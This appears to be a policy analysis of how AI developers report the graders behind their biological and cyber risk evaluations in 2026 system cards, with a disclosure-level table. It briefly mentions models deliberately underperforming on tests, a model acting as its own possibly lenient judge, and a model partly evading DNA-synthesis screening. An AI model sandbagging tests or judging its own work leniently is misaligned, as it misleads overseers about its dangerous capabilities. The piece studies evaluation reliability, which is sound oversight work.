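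OpenAI met only 8 of the study's 22 criteria for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Long answers take more judgement to mark than short ones, so OpenAI reported less about the test where the grader probably mattered more. But the criteria cover much more than grading, and the study's discussion focuses on other gaps. None of the three developers gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have changed its conclusion. The study is therefore a good baseline for test reporting in general, but only a rough one for reporting on graders.

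One of its examples shows how much a scoring rule can matter, even on a multiple-choice test. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick a single right option. When SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later tested both models and gave credit only for finding every right option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which version of the test it used (level 3 on the disclosure scale), so readers could work out why the newer model had seemed no better than the old one.

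### OpenAI's open-ended biology tests

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, alongside what was then its most capable released model. It used four tests to judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. Two are multiple-choice and need no AI grader. The other two, ProtocolQA and a set of 156 questions called TroubleshootingBench, ask for short written answers. OpenAI explains who wrote the questions, how many experts took each test and how they scored. It doesn't state whether a person or an AI model marked the answers, so its disclosure on these two tests reaches only level 2.

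This matters most for ProtocolQA, the only one of the four on which Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold. Astra scored 41%, or 45% after an adjustment for refusals. The threshold was 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with doctorates. If an AI model had marked Astra's answers with the same error rates as the grader in the worked example (70% sensitivity and 90% specificity), Astra's true adjusted score would be about 57%, which is over the threshold. But if the same grader had also marked the scientists' answers, their true 80th percentile would be about 73%, and Astra would still be below it. To interpret the result, a reader would have to know who marked both sets of answers.

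Nothing suggests that OpenAI's grader is this poor. The result also did not change the safeguards, because Astra exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as a high-risk model for biology.

OpenAI discloses more about how it handles refusals. It detects them with probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input, and counts each refusal as a correct answer. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. SecureBio also tested Astra but excluded refused questions from its scores. That method would have given Astra 86% on OpenAI's test.

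OpenAI calls its adjusted scores a conservative upper bound. That is true only if the probes detect every refusal and, on the open-ended tests, the grader doesn't mark good answers as wrong. OpenAI gives no error rate for the probes or the grader.

### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It came out two days before OpenAI's. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The 0.81 is as close to the threshold as the hypothetical developer's 34, but on the other side. A grading error would have changed little here too, because Anthropic already applied the safeguards that the result would call for.

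Anthropic describes these tasks as automated evaluations and refers readers to earlier system cards for the details. The previous card for a Mythos model is Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. STREAM gives no credit for information in another document, which is sensible because a reader who looks up the older description can't be sure that the same grader marked the newer model's answers.

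Anthropic is more open about the grading of a test it plans to drop, which measures whether a model can get DNA designs past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use. It warns that the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches (imperfect sensitivity) and pass some designs that wouldn't work (imperfect specificity), but it doesn't estimate how often either happens.

The test's threshold makes low sensitivity a serious problem. To reach the lower of two levels of concern, a model has to meet all five scoring criteria for all ten targets. If the scoring independently rejected 10% of valid work on each of three criteria, a model whose designs were all valid would reach that level only about 4% of the time (0.9^30), given one attempt at each target. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one target. Anthropic doesn't treat this result as reassuring, and concludes that its models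 can evade some screening criteria but not reliably.

Anthropic reports much more about its human graders. It prints the scales that experts used to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios and plots each expert's rating. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third considered it a very weak assistant and gave it the lowest score, 0. Readers can see that an average of so few and such different ratings would mean little. Publishing how often an automated grader disagreed with experts would let readers judge its scores in the same way.

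### The same cyber test in two system cards

Cyberattacks are easier to grade than biology answers because a program can check whether an attack worked. ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 known software flaws, hides a secret that a model can read only by breaking in. But a program can't easily determine which flaw the model used. In a different benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but got full credit for exploiting a more recent one that it recalled. ExploitGym therefore adds an AI judge to review each successful break-in and reject those that didn't use the intended flaw.

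Both companies ran ExploitGym. Anthropic says that the judge is always the model under test and that the method was "validated against expert-audited trajectories". It doesn't report how often the judge and the experts agreed, or which model was the judge in that validation. The choice of model matters because the judge changes with every new model tested, and validating one judge doesn't establish the accuracy of the next. OpenAI mentions an "agent-based judge" but doesn't name the model or mention any validation.

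Comparisons between models are also less reliable when each model judges itself. When Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, part of the difference could come from the newer model judging more leniently. The International Network advises using the same graders for every model in a comparison. A model could also favour its own work. Jin and colleagues found this when a GPT model graded answers from its own family, although judging which flaw an attack used is less subjective than grading those answers.

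The judge can only take successes away, so a judge that is too strict makes a model look safer. Even a correct rejection can hide something important. A model that breaks in through a flaw nobody pointed out may have found it independently, and Anthropic's higher tier of cyber risk is partly about novel attacks. (Astra's substitute flaw was already public, so an unexpected route isn't always a discovery.)

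Developers could easily limit this uncertainty by publishing the number of secrets the model captured as well as the number the judge accepted. Readers would then know the maximum number of successes the judge could have wrongly rejected, without any expert grading. The developers report only the successes that the judge accepted.

### A grader that OpenAI had to replace

OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on another public benchmark, SEC-bench Pro. The benchmark's own grader is a program that runs a model's attack against different builds of the software to confirm which flaw the attack exploited. While testing Astra, OpenAI found that the program didn't identify these flaws accurately enough, so it added an AI agent to audit the model's work and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

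This is good practice, and it will help rivals that use the benchmark. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the old grader was wrong or how accurate the new agent is. By "error ceiling", it presumably means that the old grader kept scores artificially low. If so, OpenAI had published a score for GPT-5.6 Sol that understated a dangerous capability, and SB 53 doesn't clearly require a correction. Developers can correct old figures voluntarily, as OpenAI did on 22 September when it revised Astra's results on a medical test because of a misconfiguration.

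Experts questioned two other results in the same system card. When Astra appeared to have broken into a web browser after 29 hours, they found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public release. SecureBio's experts reviewed the first answer ever to get full marks on its own DNA-screening test and doubted whether the method was efficient and reliable enough to work. In both cases, as in the UK institute's review of its petunia answers, the experts started from an apparent success, so they couldn't have found good work that a grader had failed.

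### How far each disclosure goes

The table covers the tests in the two September system cards that need judgement or complex automatic scoring.

| Developer and test | What scores the answers | Does the developer name the grader? | Does it report accuracy? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench | Not stated | No | No | 2 |
| OpenAI: SEC-bench Pro | The benchmark's own program, plus an AI agent | The program only | No figure, but it found the program inadequate | 3 |
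| OpenAI: ExploitGym | A hidden secret, then an AI judge | No | No | 3 |
| Anthropic: long virology tasks | An automated method described in earlier cards | No | No | 2 |
| Anthropic: DNA-screening test | Automatic scoring on five criteria | No | No figure, but it warns of errors in both directions | 3 |
| Anthropic: ExploitGym | A hidden secret, then an AI judge | Yes, the model under test | No figure, but it mentions a comparison with experts | Part of 4 |

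None of these disclosures reaches level 5. In ExploitGym, Anthropic partly reaches level 4 because it identifies the judge but doesn't give the judge's instructions. The hypothetical developer could have written an entry like any of these without revealing that its grader failed 30% of good answers.

The reasons developers give for keeping other information secret don't apply to a grader's name or error rates, so they don't explain the missing figures. OpenAI withholds the names of the products that Astra broke into and the methods it used, because some systems may remain unpatched. OpenAI also keeps its detailed weapons scenarios private as hazardous information, although it has shown them to selected outsiders. Anthropic has redacted some measures of how much AI speeds up its own research, which it considers sensitive. Neither company marks a grader's name or error rates as redacted in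 its chapters on biological and cyber risk, so readers can't tell whether a developer never checked its grader or checked it and left out the result.

### Tests that use laboratory results instead of a grader

The most important tests for the highest biological thresholds now often need no AI grader. To judge whether a model could help experts design something new, Anthropic and OpenAI ask it to predict the results of unpublished experiments, and a program compares its predictions with the laboratory measurements. Anthropic uses two such tests from the company Dyno Therapeutics, and OpenAI uses four from several laboratories. This scoring method also avoids the problem of models knowing more than the experts who grade them.

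OpenAI has dropped an older test in which models designed DNA sequences to bind to certain proteins and another AI model, BPNet, estimated how well each design would bind. OpenAI concluded that a higher score might not mean better binding in reality, and that it would become harder to tell whether a model was improving or just copying BPNet's mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a language model that grades written answers, but OpenAI doesn't extend it to ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench.

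Developers still need judgement when they have laboratory data. OpenAI writes that thresholds for its three newest tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Anthropic calls the narrow skills that the tests measure "necessary but insufficient" signs of a wider ability, so it also relies on human experts.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with sections on outside testing and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi counts 217 pages in the report, compared with 14 in the model card, and welcomes the length. But he often found scores he had no way to interpret. He also complains that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so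 that Argon always came out ahead.

Reed and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2025. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of other Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the model's capabilities were worrying. When the researchers added published scores for human experts, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. A much longer report can still leave a reader at level 2, with a result but too little information to judge it.

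In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026), xAI says it will describe its methods and results for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Meta's main document is its safety report on Muse Spark. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) compares that report with seven other release documents and considers it the most extensive single document. Meta reports that the model probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and explains why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It also gives confidence intervals, though these normally account for sampling error, not a grader's mistakes.

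Samadi mainly criticizes developers for publishing conclusions without enough of the reasoning that connects them to the evidence. Readers may not learn the decision rule, the elicitation conditions or the exact model version. Samadi therefore wants a clearer link between evidence and claims more than longer reports. An automated grader is part of that link because it turns a model's answers into the score a claim is based on.

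### Did disclosure improve after January 2026?

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Anthropic's reporting on biological and chemical tests as highly detailed and Google's as moderately detailed. It listed no such tests for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

In November, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' public reports with the EU Code's requirements on elicitation. It found relevant details in the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none in those from Meta, xAI or three Chinese companies. The Meta and xAI reports it used covered models released before the Code's duties applied. By spring 2026, Meta had published its long report on Muse Spark, and xAI was promising to describe its methods for each risk.

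Anthropic, by contrast, spent 16 pages of the Claude 4 system card on biological and chemical tests, according to the institute's July comparison. The equivalent section for Mythos 5.1 is 17 pages, although the whole card has grown from 124 pages to more than 200. The section does cover more than before. Chemistry experts examined Mythos 5.1, whereas the Future of Life Institute's November edition noted that Anthropic hadn't tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risk.

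The law probably explains some of the changes. xAI calls the policy behind its tests a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", almost exactly the term in California's SB 53. Google's title, "Safety & Security Report", is close to the EU Code's "Safety and Security Model Report". xAI's system card covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the Code specifies. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so SB 53 is more likely to have influenced its Muse Spark report, though EU law still applies to Meta. The report also follows the company's own framework.

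Other explanations fit as well. In 2025, before SB 53 was in force, Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Models also became more dangerous, which gave developers more to explain. The summer's break-ins put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to describe their controls.

There is little sign that the law has improved disclosure about graders. The most useful details in the September cards, about ExploitGym's judge and SEC-bench Pro's faulty grader, go beyond what SB 53 or the EU Code requires developers to publish. To answer the question more firmly, someone would need to apply STREAM to each test in the 2026 reports, as Reed and colleagues did for 2025 and recommended for later models.

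### Which law does each report serve?

Anthropic is the clearest about this. In the September card, it says it meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU Code through its Frontier Compliance Framework. The card's introduction doesn't call the card a transparency report or a public summary under the Code, but it lists the model's languages, type of output and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company, all of which SB 53 requires in a transparency report. A regulator would probably accept the card as one.

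OpenAI's overview and its chapter on dangerous capabilities refer to the company's own Preparedness Framework and don't mention either law. Google DeepMind says Google publishes full test results in its safety reports and summarises them in model cards. This resembles the Code's division between a full report and a summary, except that Google makes both public. Not naming the law doesn't matter much legally, because SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a system card. But it makes it harder for readers to tell which statements a developer has to make and which it could drop next time.

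In their September cards, Anthropic and OpenAI explain how their frameworks classify dangerous capabilities without mentioning any promise to check graders. Such a promise would be binding in California. They define their thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic's lower biological threshold, for example, depends on whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around capability levels.

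Under SB 53, grading errors carry more legal risk with such definitions than with a threshold set as a test score. Anthropic and OpenAI each reduced this risk by applying its stronger biological safeguards without claiming to be certain that its model had crossed the relevant threshold.

### What the AI Office may know

The public documents can't show how much the companies have told regulators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU Code, so they must describe in confidential reports to the AI Office how they scored their evaluations. OpenAI's Model Report might name the ProtocolQA grader and give its error rates, or it might repeat the public card almost word for word. OpenAI also publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards.

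The AI Office is better placed than any outside reader to compare the two companies' results on ExploitGym, because it could ask each company which model acted as the judge, what instructions that model had, and how many successful break-ins it rejected.
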